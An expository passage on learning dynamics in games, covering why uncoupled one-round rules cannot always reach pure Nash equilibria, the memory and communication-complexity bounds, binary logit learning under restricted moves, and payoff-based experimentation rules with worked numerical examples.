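### The three-by-three game behind the proof

Hart and Mas-Colell's example has one pure equilibrium, (γ, γ).

| | α | β | γ | Column player's best replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **α** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | only β |
| **β** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | only α |
| **γ** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | all three |
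| Row player's best replies | only α | only β | all three | – |

Suppose some uncoupled, stationary, one-round rule always succeeds. Then a player who is already at a best reply must stay put. At the profile (α, γ), for example, the row player gets 1, the most that player can get in that column. In a second game that differs only in that the column player gets 2 at both (α, γ) and (γ, α), the profile (α, γ) is the only pure equilibrium, so play must stay there once it arrives. The row player must therefore stay, because any chance of leaving would be the same in every round and play would sooner or later leave. The row player's own payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule does not depend on the other player's payoffs, so the row player must also stay at (α, γ) in the original game. A similar change to the other player's payoffs works at each of the other profiles.

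In this game a player with payoff 1 is always at a best reply, and a player with payoff 0 never is. At every profile except (γ, γ), one player has payoff 1 and the other has 0, so only the player with 0 can switch. If neither player is on γ, both would have to switch at once to reach the equilibrium (γ, γ). If one player is already on γ, the other would have to switch to γ, but that player has payoff 1 and does not move. Play that starts at any other profile therefore never reaches (γ, γ).

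The argument also works if only one player, drawn at random, can revise in each round, because it restricts what a player does when given the chance to move.

### Ties and drift

At (α, γ) the row player could switch to γ without losing anything. If indifferent players may drift in this way, and dissatisfied players try any action at random, the column player may move from (α, α) to (α, γ), and the row player may then drift to (γ, γ). But both players are also indifferent at (γ, γ), so they soon drift away again. Drift also fails in the second game, where the row player is indifferent at the only equilibrium and would keep leaving it.

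The theorem does not depend on ties. Hart and Mas-Colell give a three-player game in which every best reply is unique. If nobody plays γ, each player gets 4 for choosing differently from the player before them in a circle, and 0 for choosing the same. If all three play γ, each gets 6. If exactly one plays γ, that player gets 1, and the other two get 3 each if they differ and 2 each if they match. If two play γ, everyone gets 0. The only pure equilibrium is all three on γ. From (α, β, α), only the first player can gain by switching. If that player tries γ, the other two are at their best replies with 3 each, so again only the first player can move, and there is never more than one player on γ.

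Two-player games without ties are an exception. A one-round rule works in every such game that has a pure equilibrium. Under this rule, a player at a best reply stays, and a dissatisfied player picks at random from all their actions. From any profile, a dissatisfied player may pick their part of an equilibrium. The other player's only best reply is then the matching part, so the other player is either already playing it or is dissatisfied and may pick it next. In the game of Marden and colleagues, where best replies cycle forever, this rule reaches the equilibrium from the cycle in 24 rounds on average if both players can revise in every round.

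### What this means for better reply, best reply and logit

Better reply and best reply meet all the conditions of the theorem, and under both rules a player at a best reply stays put. In Hart and Mas-Colell's game, they cycle through the four profiles without γ, and from the four profiles with a single γ, the first move leads into that cycle. Other examples had already shown that these rules can cycle, but the theorem also shows that no adjustment would fix this in every game as long as players look only at the last round, whether it changes the order of moves, the chance of standing still or the willingness to try worse actions.

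The logit rule fails more simply, because its play never settles permanently in any game. In this game it also spends little time at the equilibrium. If one player revises per round and β is 5, the long-run share of time at (γ, γ) is about 0.3%, compared with 11% if players choose purely at random. To leave the cycle, a player must give up 1 unit of payoff, while leaving the equilibrium requires no loss because both players are indifferent there. For large β the share is about half of exp(−β), so it falls further as players become more precise.

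### Remembering two rounds

One more round of memory is enough. Hart and Mas-Colell's repair tells each player to compare the last two rounds:

- If everyone repeated their action, and your own action is a best reply to the others', play it again.
- In all other cases, choose one of your actions at random, each with equal probability.

When a profile is repeated, all players see the repetition and test the profile at the same time, each checking only their own payoffs. If all of them are satisfied, the profile is an equilibrium and they repeat it forever. If any player is not satisfied, that player randomises, so the repetition eventually breaks and everyone goes back to choosing at random. While they choose at random, there is always some chance that they play an equilibrium twice in a row, so with probability one they eventually do.

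Unlike under one-round rules, a satisfied player may now move, as long as the last two rounds differ. At (α, γ), the row player no longer has to stay just because (α, γ) could be the only equilibrium of some other game. If it were, the players could return to it and confirm it by repeating it. In the three-by-three game, players who start from a profile other than (γ, γ) take about 104 rounds on average to play (γ, γ) twice in a row. Hart and Mas-Colell also report Aniol Llorente's observation that one player needs only one round of memory if all the others remember two.

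Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014) worked out in *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* how much memory is enough for each size of game, with and without random choices. In the table, "enough" means that some uncoupled rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game of that size that has one.

| Rounds remembered | Random choices allowed? | Sizes of game for which this is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Two players, one of whom has only two actions |
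| 1 | Yes, and no ties in the game | Any two players, or three if one has only two actions |
| 1 | No | None |
| 2 | Yes | All |
| 2 | No | All in which every player has at least four actions |
| 3 | No | All |

Jaggard and colleagues conjecture that for some sizes of game two rounds are not enough without random choices.

Their three-round rule replaces random search with a circular list of all the profiles, which the players can agree on in advance without knowing any payoffs. Whenever a profile has just been repeated, it becomes the candidate, and each player plays a best reply to it, keeping their current action if it is already one. If nobody moves, the candidate is an equilibrium. Otherwise, everyone sees that a repeated profile was abandoned, and they play the next profile on the list twice to make it the new candidate. Each candidate takes at most three rounds, so in the three-by-three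 game play settles within 26 rounds.

In both repairs, the players search through the profiles and check each candidate. Both work because a searching player often abandons a satisfactory action for one that pays less, whereas under better reply or best reply a player moves only to gain something.

### How many rounds any uncoupled rule needs

With 20 players who have two actions each, there are about a million profiles. If only one is an equilibrium, the two-round rule needs roughly a trillion rounds, because the players must hit that profile twice in a row by chance. The three-round rule needs up to three million. Communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each knows only part of it, shows how much a better rule could improve on this.

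Uncoupled players learn about each other's payoffs only through each other's actions. A player with two actions conveys at most one bit per round, so n such players convey at most n bits. If finding an equilibrium requires the players to communicate B bits, it takes at least B/n rounds, however much they remember and however fast they calculate. Conitzer and Sandholm first used this connection between communication and the number of rounds in 2004, for two-player games.

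Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, apply communication complexity to games with many players. They start from a known problem in which two people each have a list of profiles and want to know whether any profile is on both. With a deterministic procedure, the two people have to exchange as many bits in the worst case as there are profiles in the game.

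Hart and Mansour turn the lists into a game by dividing the players into two teams, one for each list. If the current profile is on a team's list, every member of the team gets 2. If not, two of its members play matching pennies for a payoff of 1, and the rest get 0. One of those two can always gain by switching, so a profile is a pure equilibrium exactly when it is on both lists. Each player's payoffs depend on only one list, so the two people can each simulate one team. A procedure that finds a pure equilibrium, or reports that there is none, would therefore answer the question about the lists. With n players who have two actions each, such a procedure needs at least 2ⁿ bits, and so at least 2ⁿ/n rounds.

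For 20 players that is about 52,000 rounds. The three-round rule's three million is about 60 times as many, but both numbers roughly double with each additional player, so searching through a list is close to the best any uncoupled rule can do in the worst case.

Finding a pure equilibrium can be hard even when one is sure to exist, so the difficulty does not come only from games where the players have to establish that there is none. Hart and Mansour consider games in which every improvement path is finite, which guarantees an equilibrium. With four actions per player, the number of bits the players must exchange still grows at least like 2 to the power n/2. *The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (2018) shows that finding a pure equilibrium remains hard in games with an exact potential.

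Although the payoff tables have exponentially many entries, not every problem about them requires exponential communication. Hart and Mansour give correlated equilibrium as an example. In a correlated equilibrium, a device recommends an action to each player, possibly coordinating the recommendations, and no player gains by disobeying. Players can find one by exchanging a number of bits that grows polynomially with the number of players and the length of the payoffs.

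These bounds have a different cause from the slow convergence in the party affiliation game. In that game each player's payoffs consist of a few link weights, which the players could announce to each other. Better replies are slow there because they take a long path, and PLS-completeness suggests that calculating an equilibrium is hard too. Hart and Mansour's players have unlimited computing power and are slow only because they must communicate so much about their payoffs. The bounds do not depend on unproved assumptions such as P differing from NP.

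### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

Hart and Mansour also proved an exponential bound for mixed equilibria, but the proof relies on exact probabilities. They construct a family of games that differ only in the second player's payoffs. Each game has a single equilibrium, and the probability with which the first player must randomise differs slightly from game to game. The family is so large that telling the first player which probability to use takes 2^(n − 2) bits. The argument fails for approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than some ε by deviating, and Hart and Mansour left that case open.

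Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) prove in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* that, for some fixed ε > 0, uncoupled players with two actions each need a number of rounds exponential in the number of players to reach an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in the worst case. This holds even if a small fraction of the players need not play approximate best replies. For two players with N actions each, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as some positive power of N.

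In *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Göös and Rubinstein (2018) raised the two-player bound to almost N² bits. A payoff table has N² entries, so in the worst case the players can do little better than have one of them send the whole table. With 1,000 actions each, the table has a million entries, while an action played in one round conveys only about ten bits.

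The amount of communication needed depends heavily on ε. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.382, meaning that players accept an outcome where they could still gain up to 0.382 by switching strategies, they need to exchange only a number of bits that grows like a power of log N. The hard cases arise only when ε is smaller.

In games with an exact potential, play ends quickly if players ignore small gains. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the potential of an n-player game varies by at most n, because any profile can be reached from any other by changing each player's action at most once, and each change moves the potential by at most 1. If players switch only for gains of at least ε, each move raises the potential by at least ε, so play stops within n/ε moves. With 100 players and ε = 0.01, that is at most 10,000 moves. The lower bounds for these games therefore apply only at much higher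 precision. *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that finding even a mixed equilibrium at that precision takes a number of bits of communication exponential in √n for n players with two actions each.

Two-player zero-sum games are also easier. Players who respond with a little noise to their opponent's average past behaviour approach a mixed equilibrium quickly on average, and the known limits on speed are much less restrictive. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) proves that after T rounds the average play of a deterministic learning rule may still be at a distance of order (log N)/T from equilibrium, where N is the number of actions. This lower bound grows with log N, whereas Göös and Rubinstein's grows nearly as fast as N².

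### Mixed equilibria and more elaborate rules

Many games have only mixed equilibria, and in those games two rounds of memory are not enough. Hart and Mas-Colell extend the search to blocks of several rounds. In matching pennies, for example, the players might happen to play the four possible profiles once each and then repeat the same four. Each has played heads half the time, which is the equilibrium frequency, so both continue the pattern.

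If players remember a large enough finite number of past rounds, a more refined version of this rule brings the long-run frequencies of play close to an equilibrium in every game. But the probabilities with which players choose their actions in a given round may not come close to one, and no stationary uncoupled rule that relies only on a fixed number of past rounds can guarantee that they do. A rule can guarantee this if players can also store a block they have found and stop updating it.

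Recent work examines whether smoother rules can do the same without exhaustive search. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) studies uncoupled rules in which players also anticipate how payoffs will change. One such rule reaches the mixed equilibrium of one game but cannot reach the same equilibrium in another.

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) studies when players who move gradually towards a noisy best reply, such as the logit reply, settle near a mixed equilibrium. If the equilibrium is not uniformly stable, some forms of noise make play unstable around it once the noise is small. If the equilibrium lies in a region where uniform stability holds, play that starts nearby converges for every form of noise, provided the players take small enough steps.

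Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, find a similar need for memory in quantum games, where a player's strategy is the state of a quantum system. In their games, one player has a dominant strategy, and the second player's best reply is a kind of mirror image of it. In an ordinary game, best replies would reach the equilibrium within two rounds, but no physical device can turn an unknown quantum state into this mirror image. The paper gives four such games and shows that under any memoryless rule that stays at the equilibrium of each, the second player never moves.

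Two bits of memory solve the problem for these four games. The player stores a guess about which of the four states the opponent is using, tests it on a fresh copy each round, and changes it when a test fails. The two-round rule also works by search and testing. If the opponent's state can take any value in a continuous range, no finite memory is enough.

Uncoupledness may not be the only obstacle to reaching mixed equilibria. In 2023 Milionis and colleagues found a game in which no dynamic, coupled or uncoupled, converges to exactly the set of equilibria in a strong sense. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this game has special ties. In games without such ties, convergent dynamics exist, and the simplest moves straight towards a chosen equilibrium. But computing the direction of a single step is then as hard as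 finding an equilibrium.

They conjecture that, in general, if some dynamic reached an equilibrium in every game and each of its steps could be computed in polynomial time, then P would equal PPAD, and there would be a fast method for finding one equilibrium of any two-player game. The conjecture allows the dynamic to take exponentially many steps, so the usual argument that a fast path would give a fast algorithm does not apply. Biggar and colleagues prove a weaker result for dynamics that have an easily computed function that falls at every step, as Rosenthal's potential does when drivers change roads. No such dynamic can reach an equilibrium in every game unless PPAD equals CLS.

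## Comparing two actions instead of all: the logit rule with less payoff information

A player who applies the logit formula needs the payoff of every available action at each revision, so a driver with 50 routes needs 50 travel times for the current traffic. The rule also assumes that a player can switch immediately to any action, but a vehicle or mobile sensor can usually reach only nearby positions. *Cooperative Control and Potential Games* (2009) extends several learning rules to machines with such limits. Extending the logit rule carelessly can change which equilibrium it selects.

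### When players can only move to the next column

Shamma gives an example in which two players always receive the same payoff.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **D** | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The common payoff is an exact potential, and (D, L) and (U, R) are both strict equilibria. Suppose each player can choose any action. To leave (U, R), the column player switches to L and wastes 9, and the row player then gains by switching to D. To leave (D, L), the row player switches to U and wastes 10, and the column player then gains by switching to R. Leaving (U, R) wastes less, so logit play selects (D, L), where the payoff is 10 instead of 9.

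Now suppose that the column player can move only between adjacent columns and applies the logit formula to the columns within reach. The way from (U, R) to (D, L) then leads through M. Switching from R to M wastes 9. Moving on to L wastes another 9, because L pays 0 while R, which is still within reach, pays 9, so the total is 18. The way back still wastes only 10, because once the row player has switched to U, moving from L to M wastes nothing, since both pay 0, and R is then the best reply. Logit play now selects the worse equilibrium, (U, R).

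### The binary logit rule

The repair is to compare only two actions. The player drawn to revise picks one trial action at random from those within reach, then chooses between it and the current action:

probability of switching = exp(β·u(trial)) ÷ [exp(β·u(trial)) + exp(β·u(current))].

When the column player at M draws L as the trial action, the comparison is between 0 and 0, and the switch has probability one-half. The 9 available at R plays no part in it. The way from (U, R) to (D, L) therefore wastes 9, the way back wastes 10, and the 10 is selected again. These are the figures at β = 1:

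| Rule | Share of (D, L) | Share of (U, R) | Rounds from (U, R) to (D, L) | Rounds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, any column | 73% | 27% | 32,000 | 88,000 |
| Logit, adjacent columns | 0.1% | 99.9% | 144 million | 132,000 |
| Binary logit, any column | 73% | 27% | 69,000 | 187,000 |
| Binary logit, adjacent columns | 73% | 27% | 130,000 | 352,000 |

The binary rule also fixes the problem in every game with an exact potential, because a switch and its reverse compare the same two payoffs. One direction wastes nothing and the other wastes the difference in payoffs, which equals the difference in potential. The waste along any path minus the waste of returning along it therefore equals the potential at the start minus the potential at the end. A revision tree for a profile whose potential is not the highest contains a path to that profile from one with the highest potential. Reversing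 the arrows on this path gives a tree for the highest-potential profile with lower total waste, so only profiles with the highest potential can be stochastically stable. The argument fails for the ordinary logit rule with adjacent columns, where moving from M to L wastes 9 and moving back wastes nothing, although the potential is 0 at both.

The theorem, from Marden and Shamma's *Revisiting log-linear learning* (2012), requires two conditions on the permitted moves. A player must be able to get from any action to any other through a sequence of permitted moves, and to reverse any permitted move. If the column player could move from L to M but not from M to L, play would eventually leave (D, L) for good.

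The noise is still necessary. *Binary Log-Linear Learning with Stochastic Communication Links* (2014) notes that without it the rule becomes a reply process on the actions within reach, which may stop at a poor equilibrium, as it would at (U, R). It may even stop at a profile that is not an equilibrium. For example, a column player who faced payoffs of 5, 0 and 9 in L, M and R, and could move only one column at a time, would never leave L.

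### What happens to the long-run shares

Maddux and colleagues credit Arslan, Marden and Shamma with showing in 2007 that the binary rule has the same long-run shares as the ordinary one, proportional to exp(βΦ), if a player can draw any action as the trial. The formula can fail when moves are restricted. In Shamma's game, a column player at L can draw only L or M, and so draws M half the time, while a player at M can draw any of the three columns and so draws L only a third of the time. Play therefore drifts towards M, and at β = 0 it spends 3/7 of its time there instead of the 1/3 the formula gives.

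In this case, multiplying exp(βΦ) by each player's number of available actions is enough to correct the formula. The correction matters less as β grows, because the exponentials then differ by much larger factors. When several players may revise together, or the options change from round to round, there is generally no formula of this kind. For these cases, Marden and Shamma don't calculate explicit shares and only determine which profiles keep a positive share as the noise vanishes.

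*From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* combines restricted moves with simultaneous revision. In each round, every player independently decides with some probability whether to revise, and those who do each compare one trial action with their current one. This is meant to speed up learning, since many players can adjust in the same round. In the two-by-three game, the rule still selects the 10 equilibrium, because the least wasteful ways out of the two equilibria still waste 9 and 10.

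### What the smaller comparison costs in time

Suppose a player has ten actions, one of them much better than the rest, and the other players don't change theirs. At high β, an ordinary logit player finds the best action at the first revision, after looking up nine payoffs besides the current one. A binary player draws it with probability 1/10 and needs ten revisions on average. One of the nine failed draws is, on average, the current action, so the binary player also looks up an average of nine payoffs. The binary rule uses the same amount of payoff information but spreads it over more revisions, which helps when a player can test only one alternative at a time.

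Maddux and colleagues proved the first bound on the binary rule's convergence time in general potential games. It is eight times their bound for the ordinary rule under the same assumptions. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an ordinary logit player who revises picks any given action with probability at least exp(−β)/A, while a binary player picks it with probability at least half that. The proof cubes this minimum probability, so halving it multiplies the bound by eight.

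But the factor of eight is a ratio of two upper bounds, so the actual slowdown can be larger or smaller. In the table above, with all columns available, the binary rule takes about twice as long as the ordinary rule. For two hunters choosing between stag and hare, it takes exactly twice as long, because half the draws return the action already in use. With adjacent columns, the binary rule reaches (D, L) about 1,100 times sooner than the ordinary one. Maddux and colleagues ask whether two payoffs per round are enough, or whether their bound for the ordinary rule is loose.

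### Payoffs observed with error

Players may also misjudge the payoffs they compare. If every observed payoff is off by at most e, each logit choice probability changes by at most a factor of exp(2βe). In the stag hunt at β = 4, hare-hare has a long-run share of 99.97% without errors. Errors of up to 0.01 change each choice probability by at most 8%. A revision tree in that game has three arrows, so the ratio of any two long-run shares changes by at most a factor of 1.08⁶, or about 1.6. Hare-hare's long-run share is therefore still at least 99.94%.

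The general guarantee is much weaker. Maddux and colleagues prove that, under logit play with bounded errors, the shortfall from the highest potential is at most a chosen margin plus a term proportional to the size of the errors. With two players, four actions, a gap of 0.5 between the highest potential and the next, and a margin of 0.1, the extra term stays below 0.1 only if the errors are smaller than about 3 × 10⁻³² of the payoff range. The time bound is also worse, because no formula gives the long-run shares of the disturbed rule and the proof must assume that the rarest profile is as rare as N unlikely moves in a row would make it. The factor exp(4β) in the bound for the undisturbed rule becomes roughly exp((N + 3)β). For the same game with ten players, this change raises the factor from about 10⁶¹ to about 10¹⁹⁸.

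Unbounded errors are more serious. A hunter at stag-stag who compares the two animals correctly at β = 4 chooses hare 1.8% of the time. If the hunter's estimate of the payoff difference has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, as large as the difference itself, the hunter chooses hare about 18% of the time. Raising β hardly helps, because the hunter then follows wrong estimates more consistently. Averaging 16 independent estimates cuts the standard deviation to 0.25 and the frequency of choosing hare to about 3%. Since errors must be small compared with 1/β, the number of estimates a player needs grows like β².

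Ali, Coucheney and Coupechoux (2019), in *Distributed Learning in Noisy-Potential Games for Resource Allocation in D2D Networks*, study resource allocation among wireless devices that send data directly to one another and can only estimate their throughput. They define a class of noisy-potential games for this setting and show that a binary logit rule converges to an equilibrium that is also the best allocation for the network.

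Players may also ignore payoffs in some revisions. If the hunters follow the logit rule at β = 4 but pick an animal at random in 1% of their revisions, the share of hare-hare falls from 99.97% to about 82%. This happens because a random pick is equally likely to end either equilibrium, whereas the logit choice leaves hare-hare far less often than stag-stag. Maddux and colleagues prove convergence for this mixture too, but only when the random picks are rare enough.

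### Comparing two payoffs actually received

Under the binary rule, a player still needs to know one counterfactual payoff, the one the trial action would earn against the others' current actions. Marden and Shamma also give a version that uses only payoffs received. As Shamma describes it, each player has a baseline action and remembers the payoff from it. In each round the player usually repeats the baseline action, but with a small probability q tries an action drawn at random. After a trial, the player chooses the new baseline from the two actions, using the binary logit probabilities for their payoffs. All players do this at once, and they don't need to know their payoff functions or what the others did.

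The comparison is reliable only if no other player changes action between the two payoffs. At hare-hare, if both hunters try stag in the same round, both receive 4 instead of 3, and each will probably keep stag. Both try stag with probability about q² per round, however large β is, while a hunter who tries stag alone keeps it with probability about exp(−3β). At stag-stag, if one hunter tries hare, the other receives 0. If the other then tries hare in the next round, the payoff of 3 looks like a large gain.

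The table gives approximate figures for β = 4. Here q is the chance per round that a hunter tries the other animal, and the baseline payoff is the payoff from the round before the trial.

| Rule | Long-run share of hare-hare | Rounds from stag-stag to hare-hare |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs received, q = 1% | 74% | 3,600 |
| Payoffs received, q = 0.1% | 95% | 53,000 |
| Payoffs received, q = 0.01% | 99.4% | 560,000 |
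| Ordinary logit | 99.97% | 112 |

Greater precision can make selection worse unless players also experiment less. With q at 1%, raising β from 4 to 10 lowers the share of hare-hare from 74% to about 50%, because the coincidences then cause nearly all the moves between the two equilibria.

So q has to shrink fast enough as β grows. Setting q = exp(−mβ) makes each trial count as a waste of m. Leaving any profile takes at least one trial, so every arrow in a revision tree has a waste of at least m. A tree that relies on two simultaneous trials contains at least one extra m. If m is large enough, the extra m exceeds any waste the simultaneous trials could avoid, so the least wasteful tree uses only single trials. The reversal argument for the binary rule then applies, and play selects the highest potential.

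How large m must be depends on the game. For the hunters, the lowest-resistance tree for hare-hare has a total resistance of 3m + 1. The lowest total for stag-stag is 4m with a joint trial, or 3m + 3 without one. Hare-hare is therefore the only stochastically stable profile if m is above 1, which means that the trial rate must fall faster than exp(−β) as β grows. At β = 4, exp(−β) is 1.8%, so a trial rate of 1% is only slightly below it.

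When players know their payoffs only by experience, greater precision slows them both because they rarely accept a loss and because they rarely try another action. In the second-to-last row of the table, a hunter tries the other animal once in 10,000 rounds. Much of this delay comes from requiring play to reach the highest potential. The payoff-based rules of Marden and colleagues, which combine experiments with better replies, are designed only to reach some equilibrium.

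## Learning from one's own payoff alone: players who experiment

A driver who sees only the delay on the road just taken cannot directly follow any of the three rules, but can occasionally try another road and check whether the trip gets shorter. Marden and colleagues proved that in weakly acyclic games, this keeps play at a pure equilibrium nearly all the time if players experiment rarely enough.

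### The simple experimentation rule

Each player remembers a baseline action and a baseline payoff. In every round all players act at once and follow the same steps:

- With probability 1 − ε, play the baseline action. With probability ε, pick an action at random.
- If you tried a new action and it paid more than the baseline payoff, adopt the action and its payoff as the new baseline. If it paid the same or less, return to the old baseline.
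- If you played the baseline action, keep it, but replace the baseline payoff with the one you just received.

The last step keeps the baseline payoff current when other players change what they do.

In the earlier example with three drivers and three roads, road A takes 2k minutes with k users, B takes k + 2 and C always takes 5. At 1-1-1, the driver on C has a baseline delay of 5 minutes. If this driver tries A while the others repeat their choices, the trip takes 4 minutes, and the driver adopts A. Because nobody else moved, the driver has made the same comparison as a better-reply player. At an equilibrium, a driver who experiments alone never finds a shorter trip and always goes back.

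Players who experiment in the same round can be misled. At 2-1-0, drivers on A take 4 minutes and the driver on B takes 3. If one of the A drivers tries B while the B driver tries A, the first is alone on B, takes 3 minutes and stays. The second takes 4 minutes on A and goes back to B. Both are now on B, where they take 4 minutes, so the first driver's switch saved nothing.

Experiments in consecutive rounds can do more harm. If the B driver tries A, all three drivers take 6 minutes, and the two regular A drivers record 6 minutes as their baseline delay. If one of them tries C in the next round, 5 minutes looks like an improvement. That driver adopts C, although the delay on A would have gone back to 4 minutes, and play leaves the equilibrium.

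Leaving an equilibrium takes at least two experiments in the same round or in quick succession, which has a probability of order ε². Away from equilibrium, a player can find a better reply with a single experiment, which has a probability of order ε. When ε is small, play therefore reaches equilibria much faster than it leaves them. Marden and colleagues use a revision-tree argument that counts each experiment as a waste of 1. They prove that in any weakly acyclic game, for any probability p below 1, play is at a pure equilibrium with probability at least p in every sufficiently late round if ε is small enough. The equilibrium need not be strict, because players adopt only actions that pay strictly more.

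### How long two players wait

The example of the two hunters shows how the waiting time depends on ε. Each gets 4 if both hunt stag, a hare hunter always gets 3, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. A hunter who experiments picks one of the two animals at random, so each hunter tries the other animal with probability ε/2 per round.

If the hunters start on different animals, either one gains by joining the other. One of them does so after about 1/ε rounds on average.

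Play leaves either equilibrium only through the coincidences described in the last section. At hare-hare, both hunters must try stag in the same round, which takes 4/ε² rounds on average. At stag-stag, one hunter must try hare in the round right after the other does. Only the second hunter adopts it, which leaves the two hunting different animals, and from there they return to stag-stag half the time. Reaching hare-hare from stag-stag therefore also takes about 4/ε² rounds.

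| ε | Rounds from different animals to an equilibrium | Rounds from either equilibrium to the other | Share of rounds at neither equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 40,000 | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4 million | 0.12% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 400 million | 0.012% |

In the long run, the simple rule keeps play at an equilibrium most of the time. In this game, the hunters spend about half their time at each equilibrium, whereas precise logit hunters spend nearly all of theirs at hare-hare.

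The difference in speed can be even larger. In the three-by-three game where best replies cycle forever, a calculation like the earlier one for better replies gives about 36/ε rounds to get from (M, C) to the equilibrium. Leaving the equilibrium for the cycle takes three experiments and about 7/ε³ rounds. At ε = 1%, the players take about 3,600 rounds to reach the equilibrium and nearly 7 million to leave it, so they play it in almost 99% of rounds.

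### A safe version, and a version for noisy payoffs

If all players receive the same payoff as one another, they can reach the best profile by comparing each payoff with the highest one they have received so far. The profile that gave that highest payoff is their baseline. Marden and colleagues call this safe experimentation, because the payoff at the baseline never falls. Any profile can come up by chance in any round, and once the players have found the best one, they keep it as their baseline.

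The proof relies on the players reaching the best profile by chance, which can take a very long time. In Shamma's two-by-three game from the last section, moving from the equilibrium that pays 9 to the one that pays 10 requires both players to switch in the same round. This takes 6/ε² rounds on average, or 60,000 at ε = 1%. If ten players with two actions each had to switch at once, it would take about 10²³ rounds.

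When payoffs are noisy, a single good trip may be luck. In a third version, players keep their baseline actions for a phase of m rounds, experimenting occasionally. Afterwards, each player averages the payoffs from each action and lists the actions whose average beats the baseline's by at least a tolerance δ. The player then either keeps the baseline, with a fixed probability, or switches to a random action on the list. If phases are long enough, the list almost always contains exactly the better replies. The theorem for weakly acyclic games then holds with noise, provided that δ is smaller than the smallest difference between two payoffs and experiments are rare enough.

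*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) presents a learning rule without phases. Each player holds a probability for every action and, after each round, raises the probability of the action just played. The increase is proportional to the payoff, but smaller if the payoff fell below the player's running average. In weakly acyclic games, play settles near pure equilibria if all payoffs are positive and both the measurement noise and the probability adjustments are small.

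### A thousand drivers

Marden and colleagues tested the rules on a road network with 1,000 vehicles. Two links each have a delay of k/1000, where k is the number of vehicles using that link. Two others have a fixed delay of 1, and a middle link with no delay connects the upper and lower routes. At equilibrium, practically every vehicle uses both variable links and the middle one, so each trip has a delay of 2 and the total is 2,000. If the vehicles split evenly between the upper and lower routes, each trip would have a delay of 1.5 and the total would be 1,500.

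With ε = 0.25%, the vehicles came close to the equilibrium within the 10,000 simulated rounds. Marden and colleagues then added a toll on each link equal to the extra delay that each vehicle there causes the others, which is (k − 1)/1000 on a variable link with k vehicles. With these tolls, the negative of the total delay is an exact potential. Under the same rule, the total delay fell to about 1,500. In general, such tolls guarantee that the best outcome is an equilibrium, but worse equilibria may remain.

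The simulation succeeded far outside the conditions the proof requires. With 1,000 vehicles and ε = 0.25%, about two vehicles try another route in an average round, and none does in only about 15% of rounds. The misleading coincidences are harmless here because one vehicle changes a delay by only 0.001.

In a second simulation, each driver's delay included random noise with a variance of 0.1. The phase-based version ran for about 60 phases of 500,000 rounds each, or 30 million rounds, with a tolerance of 0.002. Most vehicles again ended up on the equilibrium route, and the noise disturbed them less than it did under the simple rule. The theorem did not cover this run either, because it requires the chance that at least one driver experiments in a given round to stay below a quarter of the tolerance, or 0.05%, and the actual chance was 92%.

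### Players with moods

In games that are not weakly acyclic, one-at-a-time experiments may never lead to an equilibrium. Young (2008) solves this in *Learning by Trial and Error* by letting players react when someone else's action changes their payoff. Each player has one of four moods.

A content player follows the simple rule unless the payoff changes when the player didn't experiment. The player then waits one more round before updating anything, becoming hopeful if the payoff rose or watchful if it fell. If the payoff stays up, the player becomes content again, with a higher baseline payoff. If it stays down, the player becomes discontent and picks an action at random in every round, each time with some chance of becoming content with that action and its payoff.

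Discontent can spread, because a player searching at random changes other players' payoffs. Once everyone is searching, the players may happen to choose an equilibrium and all settle there in the same round. Players can thus escape cycles that they could not leave by better replies alone, as in Hart and Mas-Colell's three-by-three game. Whenever one player in that game raises their own payoff, the other player's payoff drops from 1 to 0 and stays there, so the other player becomes discontent and starts searching.

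Young proves that in every two-player game with a pure equilibrium, the share of rounds players spend at pure equilibria approaches 1 as ε goes to 0. With more players, the result also requires the game to be interdependent, meaning that any group of players can always change the payoff of someone outside the group. Games without payoff ties satisfy this condition. In Young's example of failure, a third player's payoff never changes, but that player's action decides which of two games the others play. One of these games has a pure equilibrium and the other has only a cycle. If the third player starts out content with the action that leads to the cycle, nothing will lead that player to switch.

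The theorem is consistent with Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result because players remember a mood and a baseline as well as the last round, and because they never stop experimenting, so play eventually leaves every equilibrium. Random search is slow in large groups, as it is under Hart and Mas-Colell's two-round rule.

### Which profiles the rules favour

Young's rule does not generally favour one pure equilibrium over another. *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2010) changes two of the rule's probabilities so that it does. A content player adopts a successful experiment with a probability that rises with the gain, and a discontent player settles with a probability that rises with the current payoff. In interdependent games with a pure equilibrium, play is then at the pure equilibria with the highest total payoff nearly all the time when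 ε is small.

They illustrate this with a two-player game in which both players get 40 at A-A and 50 at B-B. If they choose differently, the player on A gets 30 and the player on B gets 10. Precise logit players would settle on A-A, because a player who deviates alone loses 30 at A-A and 20 at B-B. Under the new rule, it takes two experiments to leave either equilibrium. But when both players are discontent, they settle at B-B with probability of order ε^0.10 and at A-A with probability of order ε^0.12.

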